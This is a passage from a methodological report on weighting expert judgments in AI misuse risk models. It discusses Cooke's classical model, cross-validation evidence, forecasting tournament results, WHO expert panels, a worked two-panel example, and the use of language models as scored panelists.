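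| | Half the experts inaccurate | A quarter slightly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with an optimized cut-off | 0.94–0.96 | 0.95–1.01 |
| Weights without a cut-off | 0.83 | 0.81–0.84 |

Optimized weights were barely better than equal weights, and sometimes slightly worse. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% when Calleo included versions that corrected for dependence. Optimization probably did worse because it left the equivalent of only one or two experts in the pool, compared with three to five without a cut-off. Averaging several good experts' estimates cancels some of their errors.

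These simulations answer part of the objection, since performance weights can also do well by an independent measure. But optimized global weights lost most of their advantage in the simulations, and those are the weights that Colson and Cooke cross-validated on real panels. Colson and Cooke did not cross-validate item weights, which analysts use most often.

Dropping the cut-off may help less with real panels. Calleo's better-informed experts made partly independent errors, while real specialists often rely on the same papers and incidents. Real experts' scores also differ so much that one person can dominate even without a cut-off, as Expert A did with 99% of the weight.

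### When one expert gets all the weight

In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool had the same scores as the best expert, which indicates that this expert had all the weight. A client who paid for a panel of ten could reasonably ask why the other nine experts had no influence on the result.

Giving one expert all the weight hasn't hurt the average result. In the 49 studies, the typical held-out ratio was 2.0 where this happened and 1.4 elsewhere. Optimization often selects a single expert because that person is far better than the rest, so including the others would only add worse judgments.

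The defense fails when the best expert is poor, because optimization finds the best available combination, which may still be too inaccurate to use. On the oil and growth panel that Calleo rescored, one expert with an accuracy of 0.011 received all the weight. The resulting pool had a combined score of only 0.010, even on the seeds used to set the weights. On the political violence panel, 98% of the weight went to an expert whose accuracy was below 0.001.

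An expert who does well on the seed questions can still be wrong about a particular target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, asked eight specialists about the flow of steel through the US economy and weighted them by their performance on nine seed questions. One target was the share of pig iron that goes into basic oxygen furnaces, the main route for turning it into steel. The top-weighted expert said less than half, but the other seven said more than half, and production data later supported them.

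That expert had only 30% of the weight, so the pooled distribution became nearly flat instead of clearly wrong. If the same expert had held all the weight, the model would have used the mistaken distribution unchanged. Dong and colleagues suggest that the expert may have known other parts of the industry better. They considered separate weights for different subjects, but these would need more seed questions. In AI risk models, an analyst can at least look for target questions on which the top-weighted panelist disagrees with nearly everyone else, and ask that person for reasons before running the model.

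### Weighting after a discussion

Most AI risk elicitations let experts discuss their first estimates and revise them, as the IDEA protocol does. Two studies have added performance weights to this protocol.

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) used 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The 58 experts discussed the questions by email in eight groups. The table shows the median combined score of the eight groups' pools.

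| Way of combining | Median combined score |
|---|---|
| Averaging percentiles | 0.14 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 |
| Optimized global weights | 0.50 |
| Optimized item weights | 0.60 |

Performance-weighted pools did better than equal-weighted pools because they were more informative. Their typical accuracy was no higher, and in some groups the optimized pools' medians were further from the truth than the middle-ranked individual's.

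The other study had a less favorable result. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues worked with Australia's Department of Defence to estimate likely losses of a new type of aircraft. They excluded 11 experts who had looked up or already knew at least one answer, and scored the remaining nine on 14 seeds. Before the discussion, equal weights had a combined score of 0.41, and the four kinds of performance weights scored between 0.55 and 0.71. After the discussion, the score for equal weights rose to 0.49 and the scores for all four kinds of performance weights fell. Only the two kinds of item weights still scored higher than equal weights, as both kinds of global weights had dropped below them.

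One possible explanation is that weak panelists learn from strong ones, which leaves less to gain from weighting them differently. Eight of the nine experts did have better combined scores after the discussion, but the study had only one small panel. Both studies also scored the pools on the questions used to set the weights, so the advantage of weighting after a discussion may be even smaller than these results suggest.

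An analyst who uses both methods should score the revised answers, since those enter the model. The panel should discuss the seeds only if it also discusses the targets. If it discussed only the seeds, the scores would measure how well people answer after hearing from colleagues, while their answers on the targets would depend on what each person knew alone.

### Peer ratings, citations and averaged percentiles

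When there are no scores from seed questions, equal weights are a better choice than weights based on reputation. Neither requires writing seeds, but Dong and colleagues report that critics fault weights based on citations or colleagues' ratings for low accuracy and for often excluding people whose experience is in industry. Citation weights would also disadvantage the many machine learning and cyber specialists who work on systems they can't write about.

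Averaging percentiles is another shortcut, but it tends to make ranges too narrow, as in the earlier DNA screening example. Winkler and two colleagues suggested in 2013 that it might be better than averaging distributions with equal weights. In nine of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, however, pools of averaged percentiles had an accuracy below 0.001. In the reef study, these pools' 90% ranges typically contained the truth 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the alternatives.

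Averaging percentiles could still help if every panelist gave ranges that were too wide. Since most experts' ranges are too narrow, an analyst would need evidence from the seed questions before averaging percentiles for this reason.

*Logarithmic pooling* raises each expert's probability density to the power of that expert's weight, then multiplies the results together. This concentrates the pooled distribution where the experts agree. But if any expert with nonzero weight gives a value zero probability, the pooled distribution does too. For example, if nine experts give a 10% chance that attackers steal model weights more often than once in 20 years, and the tenth gives 0%, the pooled probability is 0%. The method is therefore a poor choice for risks that depend on extreme outcomes.

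### A panel where weighting worked and one where it failed

Colson and Cooke's data include one panel on volcanic hazards on the island of Tristan da Cunha and another, the San Diego study, on surgical procedures. The scores in the first four rows are based on all the seed questions, and those in the last row are based on held-out seed questions.

| | Volcanic hazards | Surgical procedures |
|---|---|---|
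| Experts | 18 | 8 |
| Seeds | 17 | 10 |
| Best expert's accuracy | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Equal-weight pool's accuracy | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Performance-weighted pool's accuracy | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Performance-weighted pool's combined score, relative to equal weights | about 20 times | 1.7 times |
| Held-out ratio | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The volcano panel had one outstanding expert, who received all the weight. The held-out ratio was above 2.5 for training sets of every size, so the advantage of performance weights did not depend on a lucky split of the seed questions.

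The surgical panel's performance-weighted pool also scored well on the ten seeds that set its weights, with an accuracy of 0.88. But the panel's best expert had an accuracy of only 0.03, so the pool's score must have come from combining people who had done poorly on their own. Their errors probably happened to cancel on those seeds. Unusually, the performance-weighted pool was also less informative than the equal-weight pool. On held-out seeds, performance weights did worse than equal weights with training sets of every size.

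An analyst who looked only at the pools' scores would have chosen performance weights for both panels. The analyst could have found the problem with the surgical panel by checking either the best expert's accuracy or the held-out ratio.

### A rule for choosing

The analyst should fix the rule for choosing between the two kinds of weights before seeing any answers, so that nobody can pick the weights that give a convenient risk estimate. Colson and Cooke suggest using equal weights when performance weights do better only on the seed questions used to set them. The rule below adds thresholds for the number of seed questions, the quality of the experts and the concentration of weight. These thresholds are matters of judgment.

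| What the seeds show | What to use |
|---|---|
| The effective number of seeds is below about ten | Equal weights |
| No panelist has an accuracy of at least 0.05 | Equal weights, with a warning about the scores |
| The held-out ratio is below about 1.3, or the top panelist loses first place without one of the seeds | Equal weights |
| The panel passes all these tests, and nobody has more than half the weight | Performance weights with a low, fixed cut-off |
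| The panel passes all these tests, but one panelist has more than half the weight | An even mixture of the performance-weighted and equal-weight pools |

The threshold of 1.3 is above 1 because a single panel's ratio comes from reusing a few seeds, and a small advantage doesn't justify excluding people. The analyst should keep related seeds together when computing the ratio. A low cut-off, such as 0.001, can leave several panelists with some weight and is still positive, as the method's long-run incentive for honesty requires. Fully optimized weights are still useful as a comparison, since most published studies report them.

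Under this rule, the Great Lakes and surgical panels would both get equal weights. Equal weights don't guarantee accuracy, so the analyst should also report that the equal-weight pool for the Great Lakes had an accuracy of only 0.044. The volcano panel would get the mixture if its top expert still ranked first whichever single seed was removed.

To make the mixture, the analyst averages the two pooled distributions. An outcome with a 10% chance in the equal-weight pool then keeps at least a 5% chance, however confident the top-weighted panelist is that it won't happen. If that panelist really is outstanding, the mixture will be less informative than it could have been. None of the studies above tested such a mixture, so the analyst should cross-validate it alongside the other two pools.

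## Whether seed performance predicts accuracy on AI risk nodes

An analyst who puts performance weights into a risk model assumes that panelists' seed scores carry over to the target questions. The held-out ratio can't confirm this, because it compares the pools only on seeds. Seed scores might predict a panelist's accuracy on:

- *other seeds* in the same study,
- *similar quantities that somebody observes later*, such as next year's value of something the seeds asked about, or
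- *rare or conditional events under a new technology*, such as the share of attackers who would pass a step with an AI model that nobody has released yet.

Cross-validation tests only whether scores on some seed questions predict performance on others. Cooke and colleagues used scrambled panels to show that experts really differ, but those panels were also built from answers to seed questions. Neither method tests whether the scores predict accuracy on the nodes of an AI misuse model, many of which concern rare or conditional events.

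In 2008, Cooke and Goossens treated it as an open question whether experts' performance on seed questions predicts their performance on the target questions. They thought performance weighting would be in serious doubt if the differences in performance between experts did not persist beyond the seeds. They expected the uncertainty to last, because analysts turn to experts only when they can't observe the targets.

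### Studies that later observed their targets

Cooke and Goossens describe one study in which some of the forecasts could later be checked. An investment firm wanted to know the future rents of its properties. The seeds were 16 quarterly indices of office rents in four Dutch cities, and the panel was three portfolio managers and two risk analysts. On the seeds, one manager had a statistical accuracy of 0.33 and received all the weight, while the equal-weight pool had an accuracy of 0.056. A year later, 15 of the actual rents were known. Over the seeds and rents together, the performance-weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.82 and the equal-weight pool 0.005.

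Those totals include the seeds, so they don't measure accuracy on the rents alone. But the information scores suggest that the same manager still held all the weight. If so, the published figures are possible only if three of the 16 seeds and none of the 15 rents fell outside the manager's 90% ranges. The equal-weight pool's medians were too high for 12 of the 16 seeds, and its low overall score suggests that they were also too high for most of the rents.

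This result favors performance weights, but the equal-weight pool's medians were slightly closer to the true values, and dropping any one of eight seeds would have changed the performance-weighted pool considerably. The rents also closely resembled the seeds and depended on the same property market, so a manager who understood that market would estimate both well.

In another study, experts estimated each evening where the Amsterdam Stock Exchange would open the next morning. The seed questions were also the target questions. Both pools had an accuracy of 0.95, but the experts predicted the opening price no better than a historical average did. Experts can therefore score highly by knowing how uncertain a quantity is, even if they can't predict it better than a simple rule.

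The longest record comes from the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes 17 years of assessments there. A scientific committee usually met every six months and used the classical model to estimate the chance of events such as a large dome collapse, typically over the following year. Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% had a better Brier score than an "uninformed" baseline forecast.

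How impressive this record is depends on the baseline. If the baseline was 50%, a forecast of 40% for an event that didn't happen would count as a success, and most disasters don't happen in a given year. The record is evidence that the weighted forecasts were useful, but Aspinall and Wadge don't compare them with equally weighted ones, so we can't tell from it whether the weighting helped.

Older studies could now provide more evidence with little extra work. Some of the Great Lakes targets were figures for 2025, and the antibiotic panels forecast resistance rates up to 2026. According to Colson and Cooke, the two Great Lakes pools had similar medians, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average. The 2025 figures would therefore mainly help test whether the narrower ranges were justified. They couldn't be used to test the estimates for lakes without invasive species.

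### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates

The largest body of evidence that includes AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, and its 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some questions had answers within three years, and others asked about risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes.

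Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
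| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

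Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

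The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters estimated long-run risks differently. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants answered, the analysis had about a 74% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, although noise in the accuracy scores could have hidden a weaker correlation.

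This finding contradicts an earlier argument for trusting the lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred the superforecasters' figures to the experts', partly because people with lower estimates of catastrophic risk had been better at predicting what other participants would say. This skill was a stand-in for accuracy, since few outcomes were known at the time. Once the institute could measure accuracy directly, it found no link between accuracy and lower risk estimates.

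A correlation near zero doesn't show that accuracy fails to transfer, because nobody knows the true risks and the institute could not check how accurate the risk estimates were. The correlation does mean that weighting participants by short-run accuracy would probably have changed the typical risk estimate little. If accuracy does transfer, forecasters who are more accurate in the short run should agree with one another about the risks more than the others do, because their estimates should all be closer to the true value.

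### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics asked about 13 possible AI capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert thought that an AI matching that team would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to match that team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

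Since most participants made the same mistake, this outcome is little help in deciding which of them deserve more weight. It does raise a doubt about conditional estimates, which risk models multiply together. Experts who believed that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists should have raised their estimates when it did. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters some months later, the median chance of a similar outbreak in 2028, defined a little more broadly, was still 0.3%. The two groups were not the same, however, and some people may not have heard about o3's result.

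Parry and colleagues also reported what the 15 people who had best predicted the 2025 laboratory trial of novices thought about epidemics:

| | Most accurate 15 | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 | 0.18% | 0.3% |
| Middle half of estimates | 0.01% to 0.725% | 0.005% to 1% |
| Median after learning the trial's results | 0.10% | 0.2% |

The accurate forecasters gave somewhat lower estimates and agreed with one another slightly more, as we would expect if accuracy transfers to AI risk questions. But their 75th percentile estimate was still more than 70 times their 25th percentile estimate. Ten of the 15 were also superforecasters, who may think alike for other reasons.

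The forecasters treated the trial as only loosely connected with the risk. After learning that far fewer people with LLMs had completed the core tasks than most forecasters had predicted, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which people with LLMs succeeded five times as often as people without (25% against 5%), their median risk estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

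The epidemic question itself will almost certainly never distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, that outcome will support an estimate of 0.3% only slightly more than one of 1.5%. Even 50 years without one would favor the lower estimate by less than two to one.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

The case for transfer is that stating uncertainty well may be a lasting trait. Someone who has learned that their ranges are usually too narrow can widen them on any subject. The portfolio manager and the superforecasters in the laboratory study both fit this account. The superforecasters had earned their reputation in geopolitics, yet predicted the trial's results better than the virologists did, though the differences were not statistically significant. Still, in more than 75% of the samples that Parry and colleagues redrew from the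 data, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists.

Two results suggest that accuracy isn't a purely general trait. In the tournament, the superforecasters had no overall advantage and did worse than the experts on AI questions. In the almanac experiment, scores on general knowledge didn't predict scores in a person's own field.

A tendency among superforecasters to expect little change could explain the results of both studies. It would have helped them on the laboratory trial, where LLMs made little difference, and hurt them on AI benchmarks. Seeds about slow-moving quantities would reward the same tendency and might give the most weight to people who underestimate a new technology. An analyst can partly guard against this by including seeds about quantities that changed a lot as well as ones that hardly changed.

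Critics of transfer can point to cases where the experts' knowledge didn't match the questions. In an early study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets were about the following ten years. Cooke and Goossens report that the experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, while the numbers varied more or less at random. The expert with the best combined score had an accuracy of only 0.0001. The seeds were from the right field, but they didn't draw on what the experts knew. The virologists had a similar problem in reverse, because they knew the laboratory work well but were asked about beginners.

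*A lack of feedback* is another reason for doubt. Experts on AI misuse rarely find out whether their forecasts were right. The Montserrat committee, by contrast, saw within a year whether its forecasts had come true, and it met repeatedly about the same volcano. The COVID-19 modelers improved greatly within weeks of seeing their first errors. These two examples fit the idea that good calibration depends on feedback, but neither includes a comparison with people who received none.

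Adversaries adapt, so a good judge of past attacks may misjudge future ones. The little evidence on deliberate biological attacks suggests that experts overestimated them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and the record fits their lower estimates better. This is weak evidence, because if 2.75 independent attacks were the correct expectation, one or none would still occur about 24% of the time. The experts also had no seed scores, so we can't tell whether seed scores would have identified the better judges.

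The evidence is clearest about *a changing technology*. Forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Seed questions about benchmarks would give more weight to people who expected fast progress, and those people may have been the most wrong about the laboratory. Nobody has reported how forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks was related to their accuracy on the laboratory question, which an analyst would need to know.

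Seed scores deserve some trust on nodes that closely resemble the seeds and depend on the same causes, as the rents did. For nodes about attackers with new AI systems, there is too little evidence to say whether the best-scoring panelists are more accurate than the others.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could directly test whether seed performance predicts accuracy on risk nodes by holding back some nodes that will resolve within a year. Panelists would answer them along with the seeds, but these answers would not affect the weights. The main result would be the correlation between panelists' seed scores and their scores on the held-back nodes.

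The number of experts needed depends on the size of the correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, the study needs about

n = 3 + [2.8 / (½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))]²

experts. The last column of the table assumes that both scores follow a normal distribution.

| True correlation | Experts needed | Chance that someone in the top half on seeds is also in the top half on nodes |
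|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75% |

The 33 panels that Colson and Cooke analyzed had between 4 and 21 experts. A study with ten experts would have a 13% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and one with 21 experts would have a 26% chance. Failing to find a correlation in a single panel of this size would therefore be almost no evidence that none exists.

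Noisy scores increase the number of experts a study needs. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Suppose that panelists' 90% ranges contain 60% of the true answers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between panelists. With ten independent seeds and five held-back nodes, a true correlation of 0.5 between panelists' long-run hit rates on seeds and on nodes would appear as about 0.29, and the study would need 92 experts instead of 29 to detect it. With 20 seeds and 20 nodes, the correlation would appear as 0.40, and the study would need 47 experts.

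Researchers can combine several panels by averaging the correlations found within each one. Each panel contributes its number of experts minus three, so three panels of 31 experts are about as good as one panel of 85. A study with panels of 12 would need nine or ten of them to match that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI is a suitable group for this test. It had 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both its first survey in 2025 and the one in spring 2026, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17. The institute also hopes to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. That alone would repeat the tournament's comparison of beliefs, but adding held-back nodes would make it a test of accuracy.

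The study could proceed as follows:

1. *Choose two groups of nodes.* One group should repeat familiar quantities a year later, such as the share of ransomware intrusions that reach backups. The other should be conditional on new technology, such as success rates in a trial of an AI model that its developer has not yet released. For low probabilities, ask how many cases will occur in a population of thousands.
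2. *Publish the plan first.* It should name the seeds, the nodes, the scoring rule and the one correlation that will count as the main result.
3. *Mix the questions.* Panelists should not know which ones are seeds. Cooke and Goossens found that fatigue sets in after two hours, so 40 questions may need two sessions.
4. *Score the nodes blind.* The people who settle disputed outcomes should see neither the forecasts nor the seed scores.
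5. *Calculate the correlation separately for each group of nodes*, and compare both with the correlation between one half of the seeds and the other. If seed scores barely predict performance on other seeds, a low correlation with the nodes may only reflect noise.
6. *Score the pools on the nodes as well*, under performance weights and equal weights, since the weights are what the risk model will use.
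7. *Repeat the study in another year.* If AI progress is unusually fast, people who expected fast progress will do well on both seeds and nodes, and more experts can't correct for that. Only another year with a different surprise can.

If the observed correlation across 85 experts were 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.48. Seeds would then have some value, though not enough to justify giving one panelist all the weight. If the observed correlation were zero, a true correlation above about 0.21 would be unlikely, and analysts should use equal weights for nodes of that kind, however high the held-out ratio is.

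## Using the weights across several panels and reporting them

A misuse model usually needs several panels, and the analyst sets the weights separately for each. Scores from different panels don't measure quite the same thing, so the analyst can't rank all the panelists together and favor the top scorers.

An expert's information score depends on how widely the whole panel's answers range. For example, if a colleague's extreme answer stretched the background range from 100 days to 200, an expert's answers of 20, 40 and 70 days would score 1.01 instead of 0.39. The statistical accuracy score depends on the number of seed questions. The analyst can correct for that number, but not for one panel's seeds being harder than another's.

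A risk model rarely needs such comparisons, because each panel's pooled distribution goes into its own nodes. A node that requires expertise in two fields is more difficult, such as how often an AI agent evades a company's monitoring. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions from both fields or, if resources allow, separate panels. They add that we don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighboring fields, which is a reason to split the node where possible.

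### The World Health Organization's panels

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run the classical model on 134 panels, far more than any AI study is likely to need. In 2013 and 2014 it asked 72 experts what share of cases of 19 diseases and hazards came from food, water, animals and other sources in 14 parts of the world. Each panel of these experts covered one hazard or one combination of hazard and region.

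*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reused some seed questions across panels. It had nine sets of 10 to 12 questions. Eight sets covered infections and shared some questions, and the ninth covered lead. The experts answered the seed questions by telephone without consulting any sources, but they had four weeks to answer the target questions and could use any sources. The scores therefore didn't test how well the experts worked with sources.

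Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only four of the 72 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. They think the remote interviews and the inexperience of everyone involved may explain this. The pools were much more accurate, and among the 112 panels with distinct sets of experts, only the performance-weighted pool for lead fell below 0.05, at 0.045. Equal-weight pools were also accurate, but their average information score was about 0.5, compared with 1.14 for performance weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score in only 69% of the panels, even though they were scored on the same seeds used to set them. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the figure was 97%.

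Many of these panels differed by only a few members, so they aren't 112 separate tests. Colson and Cooke left them out of their cross-validation for this reason. Likewise, an AI risk modeler whose five panels share members and seeds shouldn't count five good results as five independent successes.

WHO repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 160 experts forming 505 distinct panels (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*). The team wrote 41 seeds and gave each panel the 13 that best suited its hazard and region, so the same expert could score differently on different panels. About 11% of the scores were above 0.05. Experts who watched training videos and answered practice questions had an average accuracy of 0.042, compared with 0.015 for those who only watched and 0.003 for the experts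 in the earlier study. Training may have helped, but the experts chose how much of it to do, and the two studies used different seeds.

Accuracy falls more with performance weights than with equal weights when panels are small. In the 150 panels with four experts, pools with optimized item weights had an average accuracy of 0.27, compared with 0.39 for equal-weight pools. In panels of twelve, the averages were 0.62 and 0.60, respectively. This is a concern for AI studies, where recruiting even ten people is often difficult.

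### Shared experts and failed panels

An expert who sits on two panels should answer both sets of seeds and receive a separate weight on each, because a high score on machine learning seeds does not justify giving them more influence over a cyber node. If the panels share some seeds, the expert needs to answer those only once, but a single surprising seed result can then change the weights on both panels. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* offers corrections for dependence within one panel, but they do not cover this link between panels.

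The expert's errors on the two panels may also be correlated. For example, someone who overestimates AI progress may give high answers on both, and the model then multiplies those answers together. The analyst should therefore also run the model with that person removed from both panels at once.

When no expert on a panel passes, the analyst should use equal weights and then check the accuracy of the equal-weight pool. That accuracy may be acceptable, as it was for most of WHO's panels, because ranges that are too narrow individually can cover the truth when combined. Hanea and Nane also prefer equal weights to raising a failed panel's scores with Excalibur's calibration power setting.

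The equal-weight pool can also fail, as it did in the 2026 study for *Sarcocystis*, a parasite that only six experts assessed. Their average accuracy was about four in a million, and the equal-weight pool's was 0.002. Nane and colleagues concluded that WHO should be told the results were unreliable and that the framing of the questions needed scrutiny. An AI risk modeler in this position could run the model with several values for the failed node and report the risk under each, instead of giving one figure that appears to rest on tested judgments.

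### A chain of two panels

Suppose people attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year. A machine learning panel estimates the percentage of attempts in which an AI model completes a certain step, and a cyber panel estimates the percentage of completed steps that cause a loss. Each panel has three members, who answer ten seed questions. All answers are percentages, with a background range of 0 to 100, and the cut-off for statistical accuracy is 0.001.

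| Panelist | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Answer to the target (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 30, 50, 70 | 50.0 |
| M2 | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 20, 40, 60 | 40.5 |
| M3 | 0.0001 | 1.4 | 0 | 70, 80, 90 | 78.5 |
| C1 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 1, 4, 12 | 7.6 |
| C2 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 10, 25, 50 | 28.8 |
| C3 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 5, 15, 40 | 20.5 |

With probability spread evenly within each bin, a panelist's mean is

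0.25 × 5th percentile + 0.45 × median + 0.25 × 95th percentile + 2.5.

A pool's mean is the weighted average of its members' means. If the two panels' errors are independent, the expected number of losses a year is 1,000 times the product of the two pools' means. With performance weights, this is 1,000 × 0.463 × 0.102, or about 47.

| Weights | Step completed | Loss follows | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
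| Equal | 56.3% | 18.9% | 107 |
| Performance | 46.3% | 10.2% | 47 |
| Even mixture of the two pools | 51.3% | 14.5% | 75 |
| Performance, without M1 | 40.5% | 10.2% | 41 |
| Performance, without C1 | 46.3% | 24.0% | 111 |
| Performance, without M1 and C1 | 40.5% | 24.0% | 97 |

Removing C1 changes the result most, from 47 to 111. Switching both panels to equal weights has a slightly smaller effect. Removing M1 hardly changes the result, because M2 holds a similar view.

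C1's influence comes from a small difference on the seeds. C1 missed two of the ten true answers, and C2 and C3 each missed four. If C1 had also missed four, the estimate would have been 81 instead of 47. Since each top panelist has more than half the weight on their panel, the rule for choosing weights would call for at most the even mixture, which gives 75. The analyst should also ask C1 why they expect losses to be so rare, and report the whole table.

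The result also depends on two less visible choices, the background range for the cyber target and the assumption that the panels' errors are independent. The method spreads the top 5% of C1's probability evenly from 12% to 100%, and this tail accounts for more than a third of C1's mean. If the background range ended at 55%, just above the panel's highest answer, the performance-weighted estimate would fall from 47 to 42. If the panels' errors had a correlation of 0.3, for example because both nodes depend on how capable the next AI models are, the estimate would rise to about 54.

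A real model should report the spread as well as the mean. WHO's burden estimates, which relied mainly on the expert panels for the share of illness that comes from food, do this. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026), in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, ran 500 simulations to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. They estimated that contaminated food caused 866 million illnesses in 2021, with a 95% interval from 680 million to 1.09 billion.

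### Language models as panelists

Language models can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, and SaferAI already uses them to simulate experts. *Scalable Delphi* reports accurate and calibrated estimates from panels of language models on three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies. An analyst could score each model on seed questions and weight it like a human panelist.

Zheng and Zhang (July 2026) tested something similar in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They asked each language model for a probability for every option in multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. A fifth of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets. They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it uses neither percentiles nor the classical model's test of accuracy. By default, a model's weight in a subject is proportional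 to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model that averages 80% therefore gets only twice the weight of one that averages 40%, which penalizes weaker performance much less than the classical model does.

On a panel of seven models of mixed quality, the weighted pool answered 87.8% of the MMLU-Pro target questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model did about as well, at 88.0%. However, it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for either pool. With three strong models, weighting made less difference, and on the easier MMLU a simple majority vote was slightly more accurate.

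Separate weights for each subject helped most when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial panelists that were confidently wrong about economics but otherwise reliable. With separate weights, the pool answered 89% of the economics questions correctly, compared with 67% under equal weights. But separate weights need enough seed questions. On the seven-model panel, with only five seed questions per subject, they did slightly worse than a single weight for each model across all subjects.

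These results are encouraging for exam questions, but they don't show that the weights would help with ranges for unmeasured risks. Both benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen many of the answers to both Zheng and Zhang's seeds and their targets in training. In a risk study, however, a model could have memorized only the seeds, because nobody knows the answers to the targets.

Suppose that when a model has to estimate an answer, its 90% range contains the true value only half the time. On ten unfamiliar seeds it would miss about five and get an accuracy score of around 0.01. If it had memorized six of the ten answers, it would miss only about two of the other four and could score 0.83. The analyst would then give a severely overconfident model a large weight on the targets.

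The safest seeds for language models are unpublished records and quantities that become known only after the models have answered. A seed newer than a model's training data also works if the model can't search the web. Models trained on similar text may share errors, so five versions of one model are not five independent panelists. Until a study shows that seed scores predict language models' accuracy on risk nodes, it seems sensible to score the models alongside the human panel but give them no weight in the main result.

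### What the report must contain

An outside reviewer should be able to start from the panelists' answers and arrive at the same final risk. This doesn't take much data. In the two-panel example, the six panelists' answers to the seeds and targets come to 198 numbers, and the true answers to the seeds add another 20. The report, or a data file published with it, should contain:

- *The questions.* Give the exact wording of every seed and target, with each seed's source, true answer and date of publication. Hanea and Nane also recommend saying whether each seed was a prediction or a retrodiction, and whether it came from the targets' own field. List any seeds the analyst dropped, with the reasons.
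- *The answers.* Give every panelist's percentiles for every question under a code name. Use the same code for a person who sits on two panels, so that a reviewer can remove that person from both. If the panel discussed its answers, include the versions from before and after.
- *The scoring choices.* State the background ranges, cut-off, type of weights, design effect and software version, and say which of these the analyst fixed before seeing any answers.
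- *The scores.* For each panelist, give the counts in the four bins, accuracy, information and weight. For each pool, give the accuracy, information and held-out ratio.
- *The alternatives.* Show the final risk under equal weights, under performance weights, and without each panel's top expert. State any assumption about how the panels' errors are related.
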